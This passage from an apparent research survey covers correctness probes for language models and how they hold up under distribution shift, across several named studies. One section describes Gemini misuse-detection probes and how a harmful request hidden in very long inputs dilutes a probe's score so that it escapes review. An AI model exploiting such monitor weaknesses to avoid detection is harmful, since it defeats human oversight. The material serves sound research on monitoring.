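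Later papers often changed the feature, the training data, the labels and the classifier all at once, which made their results hard to compare. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied them one at a time. They tested 19 features on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their seven datasets fall into three groups by response format, which they call tasks:

- **Short answers:** TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA.
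- **Yes or no:** BoolQ and StrategyQA.
- **Multiple choice:** CommonsenseQA and ARC.

Each dataset supplied about 1,000 questions, four-fifths of them for training. The standard probe was linear and predicted whether the model's own answer was correct.

Some features consist of hundreds or thousands of raw values from the model, such as a hidden state or each head's attention to recent tokens. The lookback ratio also has one number per attention head, which compares the head's average attention to the prompt with its average attention to the text generated so far.

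Other features compress the model's activity into a few numbers. One keeps only the ten largest token probabilities, averaged over the answer. The most compact of the successful ones, internal variance, has just three numbers. The first is token entropy. The second measures how far the layers disagree in direction. With $\bar h^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and layers numbered from 0 to $L$,

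$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h^{(\ell)}}{\lVert \bar h^{(\ell)}\rVert} \right\rVert$$

$V$ is 0 when every layer's vector points the same way and approaches 1 as the directions cancel out. The third number comes from the determinant of the layers' covariance matrix, which is small when the layers nearly duplicate one another.

| Feature | AUROC, matched data | ECE, matched data | AUROC, new dataset, same task | AUROC, new task |
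|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, mean over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.216 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.208 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.812 | 0.216 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.185 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.154 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

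The matched columns average all five models, while the last two columns cover only Qwen-3-8B, so it is safest to compare the last two with each other. Raw features worked well on a new dataset in the same format but poorly in a new format. The lookback ratio fell from the best of all 19 features to barely above chance. It depends on how attention is divided between prompt and answer, which probably changes when the model judges a long passage instead of answering a trivia question in one word.

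Internal variance lost almost no performance under shift. Srey and colleagues conclude that structured, compressed features are more robust under shift, but the table only partly supports this, because the ten largest probabilities, also a compressed feature, did worse than the averaged hidden state on both kinds of shift. With Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the features changed substantially and none was consistently best.

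A probe trained on a single number learns little more than whether high values mean "right" or "wrong", and a small training set can give it the wrong sign. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. This explains why the covariance determinant had a higher AUROC on new tasks (0.661) than on matched data (0.529), a difference they warn against reading as an improvement. Internal variance includes this determinant, so its lead on one model also calls for some caution.

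Calibration was poor even without a shift, with an ECE of about 0.2 for most of these features. Small test sets explain part of this error, because even a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers. Overfitting may explain the rest, since a probe with thousands of weights can separate 800 training answers almost perfectly and so learn to give extreme probabilities. Under shift, the features with the highest AUROC were not necessarily the best calibrated, and some compact features stayed comparatively stable.

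Srey and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a network with one hidden layer, and then with a convolutional network. On matched data, both improved results from weak features but added little for hidden states and attention. Under shift, they generally performed worse than the linear probe, probably because the extra capacity lets a probe fit patterns specific to its training set. Extra data also brought limited gains, with most of the benefit coming from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers.

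On the multiple-choice datasets, asking the same questions but requesting one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally weakened the probes, although it did not make the answers less accurate. Longer reasoning reversed part of this effect. Probes were also worse when their training labels came from word overlap rather than from a language model judging the answers. On SciQ, a common overlap measure agreed with a human on only 55% of answers, while the judge agreed on 94%.

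### From short answers to claims in long texts

Srey and colleagues then pooled the seven datasets, trained probes on the roughly 7,000 labelled answers and applied them to long texts without further training. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 entities, including people, artworks, cities, inventions and films. One language model split the texts into factual claims and another judged whether each claim was true. For comparison, the researchers trained a second group of probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over eight other sets of entities, which neither group of probes was trained on.

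| Average AUROC for factual claims | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Internal variance, trained on biographies | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
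| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The internal-variance probe remained useful in two of the three models, but token entropy did as well or slightly better without any labels. Entropy is one of the probe's three inputs, so it may account for most of the transfer. Srey and colleagues present the pretrained probes as a reusable starting point rather than finished detectors. Results also varied widely by subject. For Qwen, the internal-variance probe scored 0.59 on claims about events and 0.78 on claims about films.

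Differences in labeling complicate the comparison. The judge checked claims in the biographies used for training against a reference text, but relied on its own knowledge for the other eight sets. It accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the training biographies and 67% in the other biographies, and part of that gap may come from the change in procedure rather than from the texts.

Srey and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, read text written by Qwen3-8B, and computed the probe's features from the smaller model's internal activity. The internal-variance probe scored 0.687 this way, compared with 0.681 using Qwen3-8B's own activity. At least in this setting, the probe does not need information specific to the model that wrote the claim. It may simply measure how plausible the claim is to a language model, which would be useful for checking systems whose hidden states are private but would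 not amount to self-knowledge.

### Predicting inconsistency instead of correctness

If correctness labels tie a probe to its training data, a different target might transfer better. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a question has high or low semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. They computed the entropy from ten sampled answers per question and set the threshold between high and low so that the values within each group were as similar as possible. The probe needs no answer key, and once trained it doesn't require drawing ten samples.

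Kossen and colleagues compared how well semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes, which they trained on correctness labels, detect wrong answers. They used TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The two kinds of probe performed about equally on familiar data, where the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On unseen tasks, semantic entropy probes outperformed accuracy probes in every comparison, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers did better still.

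Kossen and colleagues suggest possible explanations. Semantic entropy depends only on the model and the question, so the hidden states should carry the information needed to predict it, while correctness also depends on the world and its labels can be noisy. In line with this, probes predicted semantic entropy considerably better than accuracy probes predicted accuracy.

The other explanation is that accuracy probes learn shortcuts. If a model gets most geography questions right and most sports questions wrong in the probe's training set, the probe can do well by recognising the subject. On a dataset with easy sports questions and hard geography questions, that probe will still score the geography answers higher, even though more of them are wrong.

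An experiment with added context supports the idea that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. When each TriviaQA question came with a passage containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

Semantic entropy probes can still learn shortcuts. On BioASQ, they predicted the semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers very well, even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the question format. Like semantic entropy itself, the probes also miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently. And because they estimate the chance of high entropy, their output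 must be mapped to a probability of error before it can be used as one.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a correctness signal transfers before the model has written anything. They recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each question and averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. With $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ for the two averages and $\mu$ for their midpoint, the score is

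$$s = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

They fitted the direction $w$ on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text, which came from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers can learn which questions are hard but have no access to the answering model's hidden states. The figures below are averages over the six models.

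| Average AUROC after training on TriviaQA | Hidden-state direction | Question embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The embeddings were slightly better than the hidden states for judging difficulty on TriviaQA itself. The hidden states were better only on the new datasets, where their advantage was large for people, cities and sums.

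Transfer was weaker for Olympic medals, where the direction scored 0.77 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and between 0.59 and 0.68 in the others. In Qwen 2.5 7B it did worse than the question embeddings. On GSM8K's word problems, the direction was close to chance in most models, and training on more TriviaQA data did not help. A probe trained on GSM8K predicted success there reasonably well, so the hidden states carry some information about success at mathematics, but not along the direction that works for trivia.

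This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' account of semantic calibration, in which a model has difficulty predicting the result of a long calculation from the question alone. But for a factual question, whether the model recognises the person or place may already indicate whether it can recall the fact. For one Mistral model, the highest-scoring correct answers about notable people concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" clustered at the low end of the scale, below its other failures. The direction may therefore be close to the known-entity signal found in steering experiments, which would explain why it works across factual subjects but fails on word problems that need several steps of arithmetic.

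Training on a narrow dataset again limited how well a direction transferred. Directions fitted to the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, with cities and notable people as the main exception. The direction fitted to TriviaQA, which covers many subjects, transferred best. Training on 160 questions was enough for robust performance, and training on 2,560 matched the results from the full set of more than 48,000.

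### Removing shortcuts from the labels

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, kept a single training dataset and changed the labels instead. Right answers in ordinary training data may be shorter than wrong ones or differ in style, and a probe can use these differences. To prevent this, the researchers appended "True" or "False" to the model's answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. The label is "agreement" when "True" follows a right answer or "False" follows a wrong one, and "disagreement" otherwise. The four combinations of answer and added word occur equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts the label better than chance.

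Bhandari and colleagues trained every probe on TriviaQA and tested it unchanged on HaluEval and PopQA, two other sets of factual questions. The non-linear probe is a network with three hidden layers. The linear probe in the table is linear discriminant analysis, usually the best of three linear methods. The last row for each model shows a non-linear probe trained conventionally, on right-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer.

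| AUROC after training on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B:** agreement, non-linear | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Agreement, linear | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.558 |
| Right or wrong, non-linear | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B:** agreement, non-linear | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Agreement, linear | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
| Right or wrong, non-linear | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
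| **Qwen2.5-3B:** agreement, non-linear | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Agreement, linear | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.595 |
| Right or wrong, non-linear | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

In Gemma and Llama, the conventional probe did better on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if it had relied on shortcuts. However, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which could also explain the difference. Appending "True" may prompt the model to assess the answer, which could strengthen the signal whatever labels the probe is trained on. Bhandari and colleagues propose training a right-or-wrong probe at the added word to separate the two effects.

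They also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the transferable signal, since the non-linear probe beat all three linear ones in five of the six transfer tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the simplest linear method, the difference between the class averages, scored 0.672. The advantage of the non-linear probe seems to contradict Srey and colleagues' warning about capacity, but the agreement labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. Write $c = 1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, and $t = 1$ for "True" and $-1$ for "False". The label is then the product

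$$z = c\,t$$

Even if a hidden state represents $c$ perfectly along one direction and $t$ along another, no weighted sum of the two predicts $z$, because $c$ and $t$ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of $z$. A linear probe can predict $z$ only if the model has already combined them. A non-linear probe can multiply $c$ and $t$ itself, so its higher score is weak evidence that the model represents correctness non-linearly.

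By the same reasoning, a non-linear probe could still rely on shortcuts. Suppose 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones are right. The rule "short answers go with True, long answers go with False" is then right about agreement 70% of the time, with no information about correctness except length. A non-linear probe can learn this rule even though all four combinations are equally common. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be performing such an operation, which would make them vulnerable to the same confounders. The linear probes are less vulnerable to this problem, and their results on HaluEval range from 0.63 to 0.70.

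The two papers also differ in scale and in the kind of shift they test. Srey and colleagues usually had about 800 training answers, while Bhandari and colleagues had between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples, built from 20,000 questions. A large probe is much less likely to overfit with the larger training sets. All of Bhandari and colleagues' datasets ask factual questions with short answers, whereas Srey and colleagues also moved probes between response formats. The evidence so far is compatible with using larger probes when labelled data are plentiful and the format stays the same, but the warning still applies to small datasets and new formats.

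A final experiment showed a drawback of compression. The researchers projected Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden states onto the directions along which they varied most on TriviaQA, then retrained the probe. Going from 256 directions to 32 lowered AUROC from 0.744 to 0.713 on TriviaQA, but from 0.656 to 0.540 on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. Compression can therefore remove information that the probe needs on a new dataset while barely lowering its score on the original one.

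### What models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy

The experiments above kept the language model fixed. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, also trained small adapters inside the model so that it could form new features. Ten open-weight models had to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training and test questions came from different categories, such as different branches of medicine.

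Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation for the new probe was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from replacing a stated number with a probe, but Yax and colleagues were mainly interested in what the trained score measures. They compared it with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. For $M$ options and entropy $H$ over them,

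$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Accuracy and consistency are both high when the model strongly favours the right option, but consistency is also high when it strongly favours a wrong one. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

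On the medical questions, the trained score of one Qwen model correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The score was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic categories are similar to one another, so the test questions were much closer to the training questions than they were in medicine.

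Tests across datasets support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset. Yax and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the score tended to be to consistency relative to accuracy (correlation 0.49).

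Tracking of consistency appeared early in training, while tracking of accuracy came later and did not extend far beyond the training data. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model succeed and fail on particular topics. This helps explain Kossen and colleagues' result, since a probe trained on semantic entropy is trained directly on the kind of signal that transfers, while an accuracy probe uses some of its capacity for knowledge specific to its training data.

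The finding means that a score can be accurate near its training data but, on other subjects, instead measure how firmly the model holds its answer. Such a score still ranks answers usefully where the model's firm answers are mostly right, but it will be overconfident where they are not. Training on more questions from the original subjects is unlikely to help. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, mostly with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the results could differ for long answers and larger models.

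### Long inputs and the handing over of uncertain cases

Google DeepMind built probes to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks. The probes do not detect errors in the models' answers, but they are relevant here because they were designed for a deployed system, where inputs can be much longer than the training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

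| Detector | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

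The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over all tokens. A request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in that average. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the weights still add up to 1, so a very long input can also dilute the request's share. The sliding-window version computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the surrounding text no longer dilutes the request.

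Taking a maximum has the opposite risk, because the highest of a million scores tends to exceed the highest of a thousand. One probe that kept the top-scoring token for each of its 20 heads missed none of the long harmful inputs but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. The researchers had set its threshold on short prompts, where it flagged about 1% of harmless inputs.

Training on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much. No design was best on every kind of shift. The sliding-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

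To reduce the remaining errors, they combined the probe with a larger classifier. Given a probe score $s$ and thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the system accepts the input as harmless if $s \le \tau_1$, flags it if $s \ge \tau_2$, and otherwise sends it to a Gemini model for classification. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The combination could match Flash's error at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

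The same arrangement would suit a probe for wrong answers, with a larger model or a person checking the doubtful ones. The developer can choose both thresholds on labelled examples, so the probe's scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities, but its mistakes do have to fall between the thresholds. A probe that averages over tokens will probably score a harmful request hidden in a million tokens of code well below $\tau_1$, so the larger model won't check it.

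## Whether causally identified features hold up better under shift

An ordinary probe can rely on shortcuts, such as a question's topic, that predict correct answers only on data like its training set. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed predicting correctness only from features that help determine the model's answer. For example, a model may solve a task by computing an intermediate result. If the wording changes but the task stays the same, the model should still need that result to answer correctly, so the part of the hidden state that carries it should still predict success.

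### The interchange intervention

Huang and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI) as one of their tasks. A prompt might say that Mary and John were working at the station, then end with "John decided to give a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model could solve this by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copying the name from that position.

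An interchange intervention tests whether a particular part of the hidden state carries the position. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's run:

$$h^{b \leftarrow s} = h(b) + RR^\top\bigl(h(s) - h(b)\bigr)$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to be copied. The model then continues the base run from the altered state.

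Suppose the hidden state has only two dimensions and the subspace is the single direction $R = (0.6, 0.8)^\top$. The Mary-and-John sentence has the state $(2, 1)$, so its coordinate along $R$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. In the source sentence, Anna and Paul were working and Anna gave the drink, so the unrepeated name came second. Its state is $(-2, -1)$, and its coordinate along $R$ is −2. The intervention moves the base state by −4 along $R$, to $(-0.4, -2.2)$. This state has the source's coordinate along $R$ and the base's coordinate in the perpendicular direction. If $R$ encodes the position of the unrepeated name, the model now answers "John", the second name in the base sentence.

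Researchers learn $R$ with distributed alignment search, which freezes the model and adjusts $R$ so that, over many pairs of inputs, the altered runs give the answers that the proposed mechanism implies. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of altered runs that give those answers.

### Two ways to predict errors

**Counterfactual simulation** uses the new input $x$ as the source and $k$ inputs that the model answered correctly as bases. In its simplest form, the score is

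$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{\,b_i \leftarrow x}(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the answer that base $i$ should give if it had the value implied by the model's answer to $x$. If the model picks the second name in a new sentence, for example, each base should switch to its own second name. A high score means that the state for $x$ carries this value clearly enough to change the answer in many different contexts. If the model reached its answer some other way, the bases will often fail to follow.

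**Value probing** avoids the $k$ extra runs. A classifier learns to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the coordinates $R^\top h$ of correctly answered examples. The score is the probability of its most likely value:

$$s(x) = \max_v \hat p\bigl(v \mid R^\top h(x)\bigr)$$

The score is low when the state falls between the regions for different values. Neither method needs wrong answers to train on, which helps when errors are rare.

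### Five tasks with familiar and altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task, they fitted the predictors on familiar prompts and then altered the prompts in ways that left the solution unchanged but lowered the model's accuracy:

- **IOI:** they replaced common American names with Chinese ones, or rewrote the sentence as a short story with a question.
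- **PriceTag**, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds: they changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- **RAVEL**, which asks for a city's country: they translated the template, or took both worked examples in the prompt from one country.
- **MMLU:** they relabelled the options "Alfa" to "Delta", or added a fifth option stating that the correct answer is A.
- **UnlearnHP**, which instructs the model to feign ignorance of Harry Potter and then asks which book a passage comes from: they lengthened the passage or reworded the request.

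The baselines were output confidence, measured with two choices of tokens and two temperatures, and linear probes trained on correctness labels. Half the answers in every test set were right. The table shows results for one altered version of each task, using the better-scoring variant of output confidence and of counterfactual simulation.

| AUROC on altered prompts | Output confidence | Probe, last prompt token | Probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
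|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Across all ten altered versions, counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it did best on eight of the ten. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

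Comparing the two probe columns tests the hypothesis more cleanly, because the probes use the same method and labels and differ only in where they read the hidden state. In MMLU and UnlearnHP the causal location is the last prompt token, so the scores hardly differ. Across the six altered versions of the other three tasks, moving the probe to the causal location raised average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81.

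Another experiment on RAVEL varied how much the prompt misled the model. Both worked examples came from the same country, and the model had to name the country of a city elsewhere. As the example country changed from Vietnam to Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. The AUROC of output confidence over the first tokens fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

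These shifts are narrower than the changes in dataset and response format that often made ordinary probes fail. The researchers tested each predictor only on its own task and chose changes that left the mechanism for solving that task intact. They also needed a proposed mechanism to start from. For MMLU, which mixes law, algebra and dozens of other subjects, the only one they had was the step that selects an option's position, and the gain was small.

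### An independent test on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the same methods to programs written by two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged whether each one was correct with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran unit tests to find out which programs worked, and tried to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, because a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict.

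They learned a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict, using only programs that the model had judged correctly. To change the benchmark, they moved between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. To change the language, they moved between Python, C++ and Java, and kept the training and test problems separate across all three.

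| AUROC for a correct verdict | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder:** output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Probe on full hidden state | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| **gpt-oss:** output confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
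| Probe on full hidden state | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| Value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-Coder under language shift, value probing beat output confidence by 0.09. It also beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average (95% margin ±0.021). On gpt-oss, value probing again beat output confidence, which was close to chance, but did slightly worse than the ordinary probe. Counterfactual simulation scored a little higher than the ordinary probe, though not significantly.

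No method predicted verdicts reliably across benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, all the trained predictors fell below chance when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. In the other direction, the causal methods did far better than the full-state probe but only about as well as output confidence, which needs no labels.

A probe with six inputs is less likely to overfit than one with thousands, and this alone might explain the gain on Qwen3-Coder. To test this, Campos and colleagues trained value probes on random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer. In new languages, the random subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61 and the learned one between 0.70 and 0.75, so the choice of directions matters. Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation, which needs 16 extra runs per program, so intervening at prediction time added nothing.

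### Hard problems and wrong programs

Predictors of program correctness transferred better between benchmarks than predictors of verdict correctness. Program-correctness predictors trained on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, about the same as predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself. The causal methods had no advantage in this transfer, and under language shift neither of them beat the best non-causal method on either model.

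Much of this transfer may come from recognising hard problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and nine work, then ten for a hard problem and one works. A predictor gives every program for the easy problem a score of 1 and every program for the hard problem a score of 0. Pooling the programs gives 10 correct and 10 wrong, and so 100 pairs of a correct program with a wrong one. In 81 pairs, the correct program is for the easy problem and the wrong one is for the hard problem, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs are ties within a problem and count half, and it gets one pair backwards:

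$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{81 + 0.5 \times 18}{100} = 0.90$$

Yet the predictor can't distinguish a working program from a broken one for the same problem, so its AUROC on such pairs would be 0.5.

Campos and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Qwen3-Coder. They trained one probe on the hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. On familiar languages, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, against 0.886 for a probe that used the hidden state after the model had processed the finished program. Within problems, the AUROCs were 0.514 and 0.553. Di Cicco's probe, which also predicted success on LiveCodeBench before any code existed, may have relied on the same information.

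gpt-oss differed on familiar languages, where the probe that had seen the program scored 0.772 within problems. In new languages this fell to 0.609. Across all methods and both models, within-problem AUROC for program correctness was between 0.58 and 0.64 under language shift, while pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81. Such scores can help decide which problems need testing, but they are a poor basis for choosing among several programs for one problem.

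The same confounder affects the main positive result. Under language shift, the trained verdict predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored almost the same within problems (0.616 to 0.618), so the causal methods' advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which the model is an unreliable judge.

### Why the advantage is uneven

The results may differ because the researchers located different kinds of variable. In IOI, the position of the unrepeated name is a step towards the answer, and a model that fails to compute it will probably answer wrongly. In the code experiments, the variable is the verdict itself. A model can be confident in a false verdict, and its state will then push the bases towards that verdict just as it would if the verdict were true. Training on correctly judged programs can't separate the model's verdict from whether the program works, because a "Yes" in that data always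 goes with a working program.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar problem in ordinary probes. Lu took the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers in one domain, either mathematics or film trivia, and used that direction to score answers in the other. The test used only answers that the model had confidently misjudged. In all eight tests, across four models, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Because the test left out answers that the model judged correctly, it doesn't show how often this would mislead a user. But the results suggest that, in a new domain, the direction tracks the model's opinion of its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

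A feature can also control an answer without predicting whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. In gpt-oss, intervening on subspaces at layers 17 to 21 changed the verdict as intended over 90% of the time, but value probes on those subspaces did no better in new languages than probes on random ones. Interventions at layers 11 and 13 worked only 54% to 64% of the time, yet the subspaces there predicted errors better.

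A feature with a causal role does not necessarily generalise. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) identified some directions that distinguish truth from falsehood in many domains and others that do so in only one. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, the domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the factual test may favour directions learned from factual data.

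A feature's causal effect may depend on the question's format. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) selected sparse-autoencoder features that predicted multiple-choice errors in two Gemma 3 models, after filtering out those tied to answer letters, prompt templates or topics. Changing these features shifted the models' preferences between answers more than changing random ones did, but the direction of the shift was unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

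A more basic objection is that the learned subspace may not be what the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The intervention succeeds perfectly, although $h_3$ is still 1.

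In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that under the proposed test, the correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, would also count as an illusion. They also note that intervention accuracy in the real example from GPT-2 was at most 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues themselves consider the problem less likely in the hidden state between layers than inside a feed-forward network. Huang and colleagues and Campos and colleagues both intervened in the hidden state between layers.

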